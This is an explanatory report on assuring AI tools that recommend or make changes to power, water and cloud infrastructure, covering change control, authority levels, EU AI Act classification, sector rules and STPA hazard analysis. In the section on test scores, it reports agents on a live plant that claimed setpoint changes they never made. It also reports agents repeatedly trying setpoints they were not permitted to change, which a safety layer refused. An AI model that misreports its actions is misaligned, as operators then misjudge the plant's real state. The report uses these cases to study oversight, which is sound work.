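# Assurance requirements for AI systems that recommend changes to critical infrastructure

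## How changes to infrastructure are made, and where AI comes in

Operators of power, water, transport, telecoms and cloud services make changes all the time, such as taking a pump out of service, raising a voltage setpoint or withdrawing a faulty software release. An *operational change* is any alteration to equipment, settings, configuration or maintenance plans that affects how the infrastructure runs. Operators increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to read operating data and diagnose faults. Some of these systems also recommend operational changes, and a few apply the changes themselves. Assurance here means showing with evidence that such a system is acceptably safe for the particular use its owner intends.

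*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes critical infrastructure sectors as increasingly reliant on AI for their core operations. A faulty model at a bank might send someone an unneeded fraud alert, while a faulty AI-enabled control system at a utility might cut off power or water. The extent of this reliance varies a good deal by the kind of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by ERCOT, the operator that manages 90% of the Texas electric load, lists machine-learning forecasts of battery charge and of large flexible loads as already in use. A tool for spotting faulty market prices was still in development, and language-model support for control-room operators was listed only as a potential use.

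### Operational technology and its layers

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the sensor on a pump, the controller that starts its motor, and the screen in the control room. The 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US standards institute, describes how OT differs from office computing. Restarting a faulty office server is a normal remedy and the brief downtime does little damage, but restarting an OT system may be unacceptable because the process cannot stop. Operators often have to plan outages days or weeks ahead, and they keep components for 10 to 15 years or longer. Their first priority is human safety, followed by protection of the process.

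Engineers usually describe the arrangement with the Purdue model, which numbers the layers from the machinery (level 0) up to the corporate network (levels 4 and 5). The AI uses in the table come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners abroad.

| Purdue level | What sits there | An AI use |
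|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors, actuators | Readings that train predictive models or reveal a marked deviation |
| 1: Local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | A small pre-trained model on the controller that spots anomalies locally |
| 2: Local supervisory | Control-room screens and the supervisory software behind them | A model that picks up early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the operator |
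| 3: Site-wide supervisory | The historian, a database of past readings | Prediction of which equipment will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: Enterprise and business networks | Business and corporate systems | Language models and agents that improve workflows or analyse exported OT data |

CISA places predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. A language model that works at level 4 on an exported copy of the data cannot control a pump unless someone builds a connection back to the lower levels.

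Much of the automation at the lower levels uses no AI. A logic controller holds a flow or a temperature steady using feedback, with little human involvement. Some plants also have a safety system, made of sensors, logic and actuators, that brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed threshold. NIST notes that the safety system is often independent of the ordinary controls, so that a failure in one does not disable the other.

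### An ordinary change, step by step

The running example is an invented water company that has 200 pumps, with standby pumps ready to take over. Suppose one of the 200 starts to vibrate.

An operator notices a pump alarm, or a fitter on a site visit hears the noise. A maintenance engineer diagnoses a worn bearing from the vibration trend, the temperature and an inspection of the pump. The engineer proposes switching to the standby pump and taking the worn one out for repair. Colleagues review the proposal, checking whether the standby works, when it last ran and how the switch will affect pressure in the main. Someone with the authority to do so approves the change. An operator starts the standby, stops the worn pump, and compares flow and pressure with what the engineer expected. If the readings look wrong, the operator switches back.

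Written rules govern the middle of that sequence. For hazardous processes in Washington State, the Washington Administrative Code's *Management of change* requires employers to settle a change's technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the modifications to operating procedures, the time period it needs, and the authorisation it requires before making it. "Replacements in kind" are exempt, so a rule of this type would require the full procedure for a different model of pump but not for a like-for-like bearing. *Plant modification / Change procedures*, from the UK safety regulator HSE, describes it as good practice for several departments to authorise operating procedures, and bases the degree of control on whether a procedural change is minor or major. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on meeting expectations of EI process safety management framework element 12* also applies change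 control to temporary changes and to software and control systems. Change control therefore applies when a company installs an AI tool and again each time someone acts on its advice.

The last step, reversal, is most straightforward in computing. Georgetown University's *UIS.203.2 Configuration Change Control Guidelines*, for instance, call for rollback procedures that recover the previous stable version of a program. In infrastructure, *rollback* means returning the plant or service to its state before the change, which is sometimes much harder.

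AI is now used at most of these steps, though rarely at all of them in one place. Noticing is the oldest use, and the predictive models at levels 2 and 3 do it routinely. In *Agentic4PDM*, Nguyen, Truong and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to diagnose bearing and motor faults. The agents compare each signal with labelled examples of every candidate fault and propose a further measurement if the comparison is inconclusive. *From Detection to Action* (2026) covers proposal and review in process plants, with agents that draft a recovery plan and use tools to validate it before execution.

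*GridDebugAgent*, a system described in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), works in simulation. It queries the state of a power network, makes an adjustment such as changing a generator setpoint, recalculates the power flows, and repeats until no voltage or loading violation remains or it runs out of attempts. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let agents change setpoints on a real air-handling plant at a Korean research institute, with a separate layer of software that could block any command. Even when a system applies changes by itself, people have authorised them by deciding beforehand which changes it may make.

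### Predictive models and agents

A *predictive model* trained on sensor data takes a fixed set of inputs, such as a pump's vibration and temperature, and returns a number or a label, such as a fault probability. It follows the same steps for every pump every week. A *language-model agent* chooses its own queries. It may request the vibration history, find something odd, request the maintenance log, and then stop or hand the case to a person. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of AI in the running of cloud services. They base it on whether the system chooses its next observation, not on whether it produces fluent language. They still prefer specialised models for high-frequency scoring, and consider language models useful for interpreting alerts, linking them to recent changes and choosing the next analysis.

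A tester can feed a predictive model the same inputs twice and compare the outputs. An agent may collect different evidence on each run, partly because developers usually build some randomness into a language model's output, so the tester has to examine the agent's steps as well as its answer. An agent can also miss relevant evidence by not looking for it. In one part of Joo and Kim's experiments, the agents could search the plant's operating journal, which held records of the incidents they were diagnosing. They called the search tool in 4 of 80 diagnosis trials, and two of the four models never called it.

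### Five levels of authority

An *authority level* is the strongest action a system takes without a new human decision. Zhao and colleagues define five levels, and the right-hand column gives an example of each at the invented water company.

| Level | What the system does | What people do | At the water company (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: Analysis | Scores, classifies or ranks the data it receives | Interpret and act | A model gives each pump a weekly fault score |
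| L1: Advice | Retrieves, explains and recommends | Select the evidence and carry out any change | The tool names the likely fault and recommends the standby |
| L2: Read-only investigation | Chooses its own queries, one after another | Approve the conclusions and make every change | An agent pulls up vibration and repair records before it reports |
| L3: Supervised change | Prepares or executes a bounded action that someone has explicitly approved | Authorise the action | The tool runs the switching sequence after an operator approves that switch |
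| L4: Bounded automatic change | Investigates and executes reversible actions from a pre-approved list | Set the policy and review exceptions | The tool switches listed pumps by itself, and switches back if pressure falls |

The survey's published examples come from cloud computing. Software that flags unusual log entries is L0. RCACopilot, at L1, collects a predefined set of diagnostic data, and a language model uses the data to explain the probable cause of an incident. RCAgent, at L2, works inside Alibaba Cloud and selects its tools as it goes. A typical L3 system executes runbooks, the written procedures that on-call engineers follow, under supervision. Nissist, at L4, automatically executes the troubleshooting-guide steps that its software supports and leaves the rest to engineers. Only two of the 22 systems that the survey audits can change anything. Joo and Kim's live runs would also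 count as L4, since nobody approved the individual setpoint changes.

A very capable diagnostic model can stay at L0 for its whole working life. Its capability comes from training and from the data it can read. The owner grants it authority through credentials, a connection that carries commands, and a rule about which commands it may send. Zhao and colleagues formalize this by requiring that any action an agent chooses belong to the set permitted without a new human decision. At L0 to L2, that set contains nothing that would alter the plant. More evidence can make the agent surer of the cause, but it doesn't expand the set. A crude controller with one pre-approved recovery action, by contrast, has authority but almost no diagnostic ability.

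Joo and Kim's results give a reason for caution about letting a model act because it diagnoses well. They replayed nine tasks from the plant's records to four models. The largest, GLM-5.2, avoided the most tempting misreading in 97.8% of its trials when its prompt included a description of the plant. But on the live plant, 24% to 68% of its factual claims in a run had no support in the evidence from that turn.

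Across all 14 live runs, which also included a second model, the safety layer refused 25 of 61 commands. Fifteen of the refused commands tried to change a setpoint that the agents weren't permitted to change in that run. The agents had to discover the permitted setpoint from the refusals, so some of these refusals are an artefact of the experiment's design. But 11 of the 15 were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's documentation links to the one the agents were meant to adjust, so knowing more about the plant gave the agents more setpoints to try.

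### The water company's figures, and what a test score leaves out

The invented company's tool assesses each of the 200 pumps once a week, which makes 10,400 assessments a year. In that time, it finds 38 of the 40 faults that develop and raises 104 false alerts. For each of the resulting 142 alerts, it recommends switching to a standby pump. The company tolerates at most one harmful switch in ten years.

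If each fault corresponds to one assessment, the tool is right in 10,294 of 10,400 assessments, or 99.0% of the time. A tool that never raised an alert would be right 99.6% of the time. Only 38 of the 142 alerts, about 27%, respond to a real fault. The company cares most about how many of the 142 switches would do harm, and none of these figures measures that.

A *harmful recommendation* is one that, if applied, would leave the service less safe or less secure than doing nothing. An *unnecessary recommendation* would do no harm but responds to a fault that does not exist. For example, switching from one healthy pump to another is unnecessary and wastes an operator's time. Switching to a standby pump with a seized valve is harmful even if the diagnosis was right, because the first pump may have a worn bearing but weeks of running left, while the standby delivers no water. The 104 false alerts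 are therefore not a count of harmful recommendations, and not all of the 38 correct ones are safe to follow.

Assurance requires more than a test score, which measures how often outputs matched known answers on one set of cases. An *assurance case* is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The score of 38 out of 40 would be part of that evidence. The company would also have to show that someone confirms the state of the standby before a switch, that next year's assessments will resemble last year's, and that operators can reverse a bad switch in time.

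Zhao and colleagues apply the term more narrowly, to the record of a single incident: the objective, the facts, the causal argument, the alternatives, the policy checks, the approved action and the verified outcome. Their reason also applies beyond single incidents. A reader can use such a record to trace an error to missing data, a bad inference, an outdated procedure or a faulty check on recovery, which is impossible with a single number.

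In 12 of 14 live runs on the air-handling plant, the agents brought the temperature or humidity into its target band. This success rate does not reflect the accuracy of their reports. In at least four runs, they reported setpoint changes that they had not made. In one, the agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while it reported five changes, four of them with read-back values. An operator who trusted those reports would have been wrong about the state of the plant.

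### Why so much of the evidence comes from the cloud

Most published evaluations of agents come from cloud services and, to a lesser extent, communications networks, because these systems record almost everything digitally, they fail often, and researchers can build a working copy and break it on purpose. One study in Zhao and colleagues' survey draws on more than 40,000 incidents at Microsoft, and another draws on more than 100,000 production incidents. By contrast, Joo and Kim had four real incidents from which to build diagnosis tasks, and they had to reconstruct two of them from values in the operating journal because the database no longer went back that far.

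If a water company has 40 faults a year, only a small fraction of them will be dangerous. CISA lists the difficulty of capturing safety-related edge cases among the data problems that owners of operational technology (OT) face. Simulation helps, but *GridDebugAgent* was tested on 39 failure scenarios in standard model networks of 14, 30 and 57 nodes, which are quite different from a live grid. *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics* (2026) concludes in its literature review that systematic evaluation of language models' industrial diagnoses remains an open challenge.

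Physical effects may also be irreversible. STRATUS, the other cloud system in the survey with authority to make changes, comes with a guarantee that its repairs will not leave the service worse off, which depends partly on being able to undo them faithfully. Cloud engineers can often make this possible, but at a pumping station, switching back to the first pump restores the setting without repairing a main that burst in the pressure surge. The available remedies also differ among cloud platforms. Restarting an instance is routine on some and unavailable to the customer on others, and Zhao and colleagues warn that such differences limit the transfer of methods even between cloud architectures.

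Some controllers need a response within a fixed and very short interval, and CISA cautions that AI systems may not meet such limits, which matters most where the AI takes part in control. One research question in *From Detection to Action* is whether agents can derive a corrective action within a reasonable time. In Joo and Kim's replayed tasks, each trial could last up to 25 minutes, which is acceptable for a worn bearing but too slow for a pressure surge. The plant can also respond slowly. When the agents raised the air-supply setpoint, the chamber took about an hour to reach its target temperature in the four runs that reached it, so for most of that hour nobody could tell from the temperature alone whether the change had worked.

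## Which laws, standards and official guidance apply

Operators must first comply with rules that don't mention AI. For example, Washington State's management-of-change rule applies to an employer with a hazardous process whether an engineer or an AI system proposed the change. Operating licences and cybersecurity regulations work in much the same way because they apply to the plant and the people who run it. Rules written for AI add further obligations.

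The search for obligations starts with which authority regulates the plant and what the owner must do before changing anything. The next step is to check which laws apply to the AI tool. Some laws classify an AI system by its purpose or by the harm its failure could cause, so they can apply to the same software at one site and not at another. Other documents, such as a purchase contract or a technical standard cited in a licence, are binding only because somebody agreed to them. Everything else is voluntary, including most of what public bodies have published about AI in infrastructure.

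### When the EU AI Act covers a tool that only advises

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, attaches its most detailed duties to "high-risk" systems. These include AI meant to serve as a safety component in running critical digital services, road traffic, or supplies of electricity, gas, heat and water. The Act applies to anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are established (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act).

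A component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure would endanger the health and safety of people or property. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, specifies that a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose, as the provider defines it, is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. It also excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of, for example, performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience. Its next paragraph, however, includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so a vendor cannot avoid the classification by calling such a system an optimiser.

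Neither test depends on whether the system advises or acts. Similarly, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that having a person in the loop does not change what the system is for, so an approval step does not by itself take a tool out of the high-risk class. The draft's examples, some of which appear below, are harder to reconcile with this position.

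| Sector | High-risk in the draft | Not high-risk in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Water | A pressure sensor in a monitoring system; prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
| Electricity | Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Warnings of impending outages; anomaly detection that an operator checks |
| Gas | No example | Predictive maintenance for pipelines, with independent safety systems |
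| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to monitored traffic | Traffic analysis that triggers no changes; predictive maintenance as one safeguard among several |
| Digital | Fire alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Trouble-ticket handling; prediction of network load |

Purely advisory tools appear in both columns. The sewage model only predicts, yet it is high-risk. The two electricity anomaly detectors are nearly the same product but are classified differently. The European Commission excludes the outage-warning system from the high-risk category because it does not act by itself, is one precaution among several, and would not cause an outage by raising a false alarm. This reasoning deals well with false alarms, but for missed warnings it relies on the assumption that other safeguards would catch the problem. That assumption becomes less safe as control-room staff come to rely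 on the tool.

Suppose the invented water company is in the EU. Its tool finds worn bearings, and the draft's list of safety functions includes detecting maintenance needs, such as worn parts, that may directly threaten the infrastructure and cause physical harm if neglected. However, the draft excludes the gas pipeline tool, which also predicts maintenance needs, because it controls no safety function and the existing safety systems work without it.

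The company therefore has to work out what happens when the tool misses a fault. If the pump trips and a standby starts automatically, the only result is a repair, and the tool is probably out of scope. If pressure in the main could collapse and let in contaminated water before anything else reacted, the tool is probably in scope. Under the draft, assessors should take account of a backup that could prevent the harm. The draft also treats an effect on the availability of a service as insufficient, at least in its traffic example. A recommendation that leaves a district without water for an afternoon could therefore be harmful by any operator's standard and still be out of scope.

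In the draft, the Commission interprets the Act as covering only operators that a member state has identified as "critical entities" under a separate directive on resilience, so the same tool can be high-risk at one utility but not at another. The Commission also assesses linked components together. If one agent diagnoses, a second drafts the switching sequence and a third executes it, a vendor cannot classify the diagnostic agent separately when the agents' joint purpose is high-risk.

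The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, before the July amendments. They focus on whether a system directly protects the infrastructure, so they fit the first test better than the second, which concerns the consequences of failure. The volume on general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. An operator should check for a later version before relying on an example, and obtain the vendor's classification and its reasons in writing.

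The Act lets a provider exempt a listed system that performs only a limited task, such as a narrow procedural or preparatory one. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, expects this exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects the plant does more than preparatory work.

### What the Act requires of a high-risk system

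The July amendments did not change the articles on risk management, logging, human oversight and accuracy. Most of these duties fall on the provider, who develops the system or sells it under their own name. The operator is usually the "deployer" and has fewer duties.

Article 9 requires the provider to identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, and to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. The invented company's limit of one harmful switch in ten years could serve as such a threshold. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, and Article 26 requires the deployer to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The invented company gets about 71 alerts in six months, which is far too few to show whether the tool meets a ten-year limit, so the company would want to keep its logs for much longer than the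 law requires.

Article 14 of the Act requires that people can understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough), override an output, and stop the system. These human oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, context and autonomy, so they differ, at least in degree, between systems that advise and systems that act. For a tool that recommends switching pumps, oversight mainly means an operator with the time and information to refuse. A tool that switches pumps by itself also needs a stop function that leaves them in a safe state. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

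Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act sets no number. The provider declares the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. A vendor could declare that the invented company's tool is right in 99.0% of assessments without telling the buyer how many switches would do harm, so the buyer needs to specify the metric in the contract.

The provider of a pump tool assesses its own compliance, and nobody outside has to check it beforehand, though the authorities may examine the file later. Among the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies, according to the European Parliament and Council.

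### When the duties start

None of these high-risk duties applies yet in December 2026. The July amendments moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include infrastructure, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety laws. Providers and deployers must already take measures to support AI literacy among staff who operate AI systems, whatever the systems' risk class, though they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy.

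A high-risk system that was on the market or in use before 2 December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the European Parliament and Council, this exemption applies to a type and model, so a vendor may keep selling units of the same design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A municipal water utility should therefore check whether it counts as a public authority, because this could determine whether the Act ever applies to a tool it installs in 2027.

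The late standards that caused the delay also affect anyone preparing early. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that one such standard, on quality management, had appeared that month and the rest were still in development. A vendor therefore cannot yet accurately claim to meet "the AI Act standard" for accuracy or human oversight, because those standards are unfinished.

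### Electricity, nuclear power and aviation

US electricity companies must follow reliability standards that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and the federal energy regulator approves. They cover equipment, software and staff, and have no separate category for AI. NERC's cybersecurity standards apply to a device if its failure or misuse would affect the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. An AI tool that can open a breaker could easily meet that test, while one that gives weekly maintenance advice based on exported data usually would not.

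For covered systems of medium or high impact, CIP-010 requires the owner to authorise and document changes to installed software, which would include replacing a model. PER-003 requires certified operators in real-time control posts, so a certified person is on duty whatever a tool recommends. NERC has published advice on AI in control rooms, including human factors, but utilities are not required to follow it.

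Nuclear regulators likewise begin with the change to the plant. In the United States, a licensee may alter a plant without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) only if the change meets set criteria. For example, it must not cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction. In the UK, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets goals and expects licensees to demonstrate that they meet them. A standard licence condition also requires licensees to have arrangements for controlling modifications according to their safety significance. Neither regime exempts AI tools or provides a separate process for them.

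The NRC's strategic plan for AI, which covers 2023 to 2027, includes a scale from AI that provides insight for human decisions to AI that operates fully autonomously. The scale is a planning aid and creates no requirements. The European Commission places safety components for nuclear energy production outside the AI Act's infrastructure category, although AI in the electrical parts of a nuclear station could still fall within it.

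The scale closest to this report's authority levels comes from a 2024 concept paper by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. Level 1 AI assists a person, and its upper half, level 1B, covers decision support. Level 2 is teamwork between a person and an AI system that can carry out actions, and level 3 is advanced automation. The invented company's tool would be at level 1B while it only recommends a standby pump. If it switched pumps itself, it would move to level 2 or 3, depending on how far a person could still supervise and override it, and the expected evidence would increase with the level.

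The concept paper is guidance, while EU aviation law is binding. The European Parliament and Council now require the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. The July amendments treat machinery similarly. This also affects water companies, because if a manufacturer builds an AI safety component into a machine such as a pump set, the detailed requirements will come from machinery law, through rules that must apply by 2 August 2028.

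### Functional safety standards

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. The general standard for it, IEC 61508, grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels, each with a target for dangerous failures. For a function in frequent use, the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The invented company's tolerance of one harmful switch in ten years is slightly looser. The two measures aren't identical, but the comparison suggests the company should not count the tool as one of its safety systems, even if it performs as hoped.

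IEC 61508 predates modern machine learning, and its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at any safety integrity level above the lowest. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, covers newer methods. It classifies AI by how well existing functional safety methods can deal with the technology and by how the AI relates to the safety function. The second classification distinguishes AI that can make decisions within that function, AI that could affect it indirectly, and AI that is separated well enough that it cannot interfere. As a technical report, it contains no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, so a supplier can claim conformity with it.

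These documents favour keeping an advisory tool separate from the safety system. If an independent pressure trip protects the main, the company has to show that the tool cannot disable or delay the trip, which is far easier than showing that a neural network meets an integrity level. If the tool can send commands, the safety argument must also cover those commands, including any that would repeatedly push the plant towards the trip. Both documents are voluntary but become binding where a regulator, licence or contract requires them.

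### The joint guidance on operational technology

The December 2025 guidance from CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and agencies in five other countries is the most specific official document on AI in operational technology (OT). According to its disclaimer, the guidance imposes no requirements and overrides no existing legal obligations, and any action taken under it is voluntary.

The guidance has four principles. The first is to understand AI, including its particular risks and the skills staff need. The second is to consider whether the OT setting needs AI at all, and the agencies advise owners to check first whether an established technology would work. The third is to set up governance and assurance, including testing. The fourth is to build in oversight and failsafe practices, because humans remain responsible for functional safety.

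The third principle covers the testing sequence. An operator begins on infrastructure built for testing, with simple, low-fidelity tests that can be repeated quickly. As the system matures, the operator moves to more realistic non-production systems with real hardware in the loop. Virtual controllers can speed up testing that doesn't need to model physical effects. The system enters production only after sufficient testing of this kind, and then for further testing. The agencies do not define "sufficient" or give an error rate, number of cases or length of trial, so two operators could follow the sequence faithfully and gather very different amounts of evidence.

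The guidance separates passive systems from active ones by their authority. A passive system makes recommendations, which the operator feeds into the existing change management process. The invented company would therefore treat each of its 142 yearly alerts as a proposed change like any other. The agencies also want operators to know how a system's false positives compare with the base rate of true ones. The invented company has 104 false alerts and 38 correct ones a year. For a read-only maintenance tool, the agencies recommend logging inputs and outputs, and they prefer designs that push data out of the OT network without giving the tool a standing connection into it.

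Active systems influence control directly, and the agencies warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. They advise owners to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop", rather than ban it, citing safety and delays in response. Where AI does update control logic, they suggest safety thresholds, alternative sensors or changes of state that create points at which a person can step in. They also want thresholds at which the plant falls back to non-AI control. They are firmer about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

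An operator can make much of this binding by contract. The agencies suggest terms that require the vendor to describe every AI feature, disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice, and let the operator switch features off. The European Commission describes a similar approach for the AI Act, in which a critical entity may demand compliance in its tender documents without revealing that it is a critical entity.

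### NIST's planned profile

NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and NIST is preparing a version for critical infrastructure. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 7 April 2026) is a concept note that outlines the plan and contains no requirements yet. The profile is meant to guide operators towards particular risk management practices and help them state their needs in terms that developers and suppliers can act on.

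The note's examples of systems that advise are diagnostic assistants that give traceable, auditable reasons for their recommendations, and plant monitoring that checks for conditions outside the range in which the system was verified. Its examples of systems that act are cybersecurity agents with tested guardrails, robots with redundant safety systems and fail-safe controllers, and optimisation systems that degrade gracefully and alert a supervisor.

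Sheh and Stanley also list "the need for deterministic behavior" among the sector's stringent requirements. A language-model agent that gathers different evidence on each run would struggle to meet this requirement, unless the profile applies it to the software around the model, such as a deterministic layer that blocks forbidden commands. The note leaves this open, and for anyone buying an agent it is probably the most important question for the finished profile to answer.

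### Whether voluntary guidance is enough

Pendleton and colleagues argue in their December 2026 Carnegie paper that AI adoption is outpacing the ability to safeguard against its risks, and that few guardrails have emerged. Their main precedent is utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving fewer people able to intervene or reverse course, and they want remedies in place before changes become prohibitively expensive. They think AI investment currently has enough momentum to absorb the cost of added resilience. They address their recommendations to both governments and companies, and see reflexive opposition to regulation in the United States as an obstacle.

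The EU's own amendments to the AI Act set out a concrete case against new rules. The European Parliament and Council found that complying with the Act was more burdensome than expected because the standards and national authorities that companies needed were late. They judged that the old definition of a safety component could cover systems that did not justify the high-risk label. They were also concerned about overlap with existing sector laws, so they moved machinery to its own regime. In the United States, NIST pursues related aims by voluntary means, and hopes its profile will make operators more confident about deploying AI agents and give vendors greater certainty.

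These objections are good reasons to write the technical standards before enforcing the law and to tailor requirements to each sector. They are weaker reasons to rely on voluntary guidance indefinitely. CISA and its partners observe that international AI standards mostly suit office IT and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for operational technology. If so, a mandate issued now would have few suitable standards to cite, but operators following voluntary guidance would lack the same standards, and nobody would check how they managed without them.

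The Carnegie argument's comparison with the internet shows that dependence on a technology can grow faster than its defences, but not how often AI tools in infrastructure fail today. The phrase "few guardrails" also fits rules about AI better than rules about changing a plant, which are old and often strict.

Those older change-control rules suit the review of a single change recommended by an AI tool. A reviewer who must record the technical basis for switching a pump can't simply write that the model recommended it. But the rules cover one change at a time, and they don't make anyone responsible for counting how many of a year's 142 recommendations were wrong or would have done harm. The AI Act would require the provider of a high-risk system to produce that sort of evidence from December 2027. For the many advisory tools outside the high-risk class, and for most operators outside the EU,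 it will be collected only if someone decides to do so.

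## Stating what the system may do and how much error is tolerable

Whoever decides to collect that evidence needs a claim for it to support. "The tool is safe" won't do, because no test could prove it wrong. The invented water company could write this instead:

> This claim covers switches to a standby pump that the tool recommends and a trained operator approves, for the 200 listed pumps in normal supply conditions. At most one such switch in ten years will leave the service less safe or less secure than doing nothing would have.

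Each phrase then needs a definition that readers can look up. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) does this for an insulin infusion pump that its makers call "adequately safe for routine use". A design document identifies the pump, the user's guide defines routine use, and official guidance defines adequate safety. For the water company, an asset register would list the pumps by model, and a range of flows and pressures would define normal supply. The word "advice" sets the authority level at L1.

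The claim should also cover the people around the tool. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) gives the example of a cancer-screening system whose safety requirements depend on how closely an independent clinician examines its output. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa et al., 2025) uses an "operational view" for grids, railways and air traffic, which maps the users, other systems, regulations and physical conditions that affect the system from outside. The company can use this view to find what else to include in the claim.

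The claim should also state when it lapses. Zhao and colleagues would withdraw a system's authority when its evidence, its interface or its operating conditions change materially. People can disagree about what counts as material, so the company would do better to list events that anyone can check, such as a new version of the model, a different type of vibration sensor, a pump model missing from the register, or a night shift with nobody trained on the tool. After any of these, engineers go back to diagnosing without the system until someone re-establishes the claim.

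### How a recommendation can do harm

A harmful switch can happen even when every part of the tool works as designed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits this problem because it examines decisions and commands as well as broken parts. It also starts with the plant rather than the model. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK nuclear regulator, also recommends starting with the plant. Developers rarely specify how an AI system should behave, and its reasoning is opaque, so analysing the AI component alone is very hard.

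Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides the method into four steps. The first is to list the losses that the owner wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will cause a loss in some worst-case environment. At the water company, "the main falls below its minimum pressure" is a hazard because it could make people ill if a pipe in dirty ground is cracked. "The standby's valve has seized" is only a cause, and an analyst who starts with causes tends to overlook the less obvious ones.

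The second step is to draw who controls what. Here the tool advises the operator, the operator commands the pump controller, and flow and pressure readings come back up the chain. In the third step, the analyst looks for ways each command or piece of advice could produce a hazard. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives four types: the action is missing, the action itself causes the hazard, it comes too early, too late or out of order, or it stops too soon. The fourth step is to work out why each of these might happen, and why people might fail to follow safe instructions or carry them out properly.

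Applied to the advice "switch to the standby", the analysis might produce the following.

| What goes wrong | At the water company (invented) | Requirement that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | The vibration comes from a blocked intake that both pumps share, so the standby soon fails too | Check intake pressure before any switch |
| Right action, wrong target | A fitter has swapped the sensors of pumps 14 and 41, so the operator stops a healthy pump and the worn one runs on | Check sensor labels against the pumps after every repair |
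| Too early | The standby is still awaiting a repair | Read the standby's status before advising |
| Too late | The bearing seizes between two weekly assessments | Assess pumps more often where a main depends on one of them |
| No recommendation | The tool misses 2 of the year's 40 faults | Keep the vibration alarms and site visits |
| Correct advice, misread | Told to "switch pump 14 to standby", the operator puts pump 14 into standby mode and starts nothing | Word the advice as "start 14B, then stop 14A" |

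Most of these requirements concern labels, procedures and wording, and a more accurate model would not remove the need for them.

The same analysis applies to the operator's approval. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of public-sector algorithms, treats a person's failure to overturn a wrong recommendation they could have overturned as an unsafe control action of the "missing" type. An analyst who relies on the operator to catch errors therefore has to ask what the operator would see and how long they would have to act.

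STPA produces scenarios and requirements. It doesn't estimate how often each scenario will occur, so the company needs a separate calculation for that.

### From a tolerable accident rate to an error rate

The invented company tolerates one harmful switch in ten years. The tool makes 142 recommendations a year, or 1,420 in ten years, so the tolerable rate is

1 ÷ 1,420 ≈ 0.0007, or about 0.07% of recommendations.

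The tolerable error rate is the share of recommendations that may reach the plant as harmful switches. The tool can give harmful advice more often than that if operators or interlocks (independent mechanisms that block an action unless set conditions are met) stop enough of it. Working out how much each safeguard can be relied on to stop takes further calculation.

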